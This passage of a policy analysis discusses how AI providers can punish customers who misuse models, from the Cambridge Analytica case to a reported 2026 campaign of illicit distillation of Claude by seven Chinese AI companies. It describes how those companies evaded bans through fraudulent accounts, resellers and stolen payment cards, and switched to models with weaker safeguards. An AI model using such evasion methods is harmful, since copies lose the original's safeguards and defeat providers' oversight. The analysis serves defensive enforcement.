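- Cambridge Analytica closed in 2018, and in 2020 a British government agency secured a seven-year ban on its former chief executive, Alexander Nix, running companies.
- Kogan and Nix accepted FTC orders to delete the data and not to mislead people about how they use personal information. Neither had to pay a fine.
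- The University of Cambridge paid nothing, although the British data protection regulator asked universities to examine the risks when academics also use personal data in their own companies.

Institutional punishment was almost useless against Kogan because he both worked for a university and ran a company. The university regarded the quiz as the company's business, which left Kogan responsible for disciplining himself. A provider would have the same problem if it relied on any small company to discipline its founder.

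An AI provider could deal with part of this problem by approving a professor's university and company separately, with a different login for each. If the professor used the university's login for the company's work, the records might at least show a project that didn't match the university's application. If one person controls the company, the provider should also reserve the right to ban that person. Otherwise they could close the company and apply again under a new company name.

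The penalties on Facebook suggest that regulators could also punish providers that don't enforce their rules, which would give providers more reason to act against valuable customers. Large developers already face penalties in California if they break their own published safety frameworks, but for those penalties to apply here, the frameworks would need to include clear promises about suspending customers.

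### When the company is the one copying the model

Sometimes a company misuses a model as part of its business. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic described illicit distillation of Claude by seven AI companies based in China. It attributed the campaigns to specific companies "with high confidence" and gave totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
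|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main groups |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover very different periods. If Alibaba spread its copying evenly over three months, it averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day. DeepSeek copied much less in total but averaged over 860,000 a day, more than half of Alibaba's rate.

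The other two companies were SenseTime, which bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which used a shell company to resell access to American models. The shell company did not disclose its link to MiniMax, and Anthropic thinks MiniMax set it up to collect users' exchanges with the models.

None of this copying involved restricted access. Anthropic observed no attempts against Mythos, and the companies mostly reached Claude through resellers that used fake identities and stolen payment cards. Alibaba used the copied reasoning to help train its Qwen models, so its staff were apparently doing their jobs and it had no reason to discipline them.

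Account bans didn't stop the copying. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Public exposure doesn't seem to have worked either. In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude, and all three appeared again in the September report.

Technical barriers had more effect, at least on Zhipu. It tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities but gave up after the model's safeguards made the attempt less productive. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A shared exclusion list wouldn't have prevented the switch, since Zhipu was using false accounts.

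Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, so that it can ban those accounts together. It also requires identity checks when it sees signs of resale, and gives users summaries of Claude's reasoning, which are less useful than the full reasoning for training a copy.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check most of its account records, but its detailed descriptions of each operation make the accusations more believable. Anthropic named seven rivals but apparently never named the vendor in the Mythos incident. It may have a good security reason, but a provider also has less to lose by naming a competitor than by naming a supplier.

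A company with approved access would find it much harder to hide copying on this scale, because it would have a limited number of verified users and millions of requests from them would stand out. The provider could also sue the company under their contract.

Revoking access alone might still not deter a company from copying a model, because with a good copy it would need the original much less, just as it would if it could use a rival's model. Anthropic also found that copying a model's general reasoning can help produce dangerous biological or cyber abilities, even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards don't carry over to the copy, so the provider needs to stop the copying before the company has collected enough answers to train a copy.
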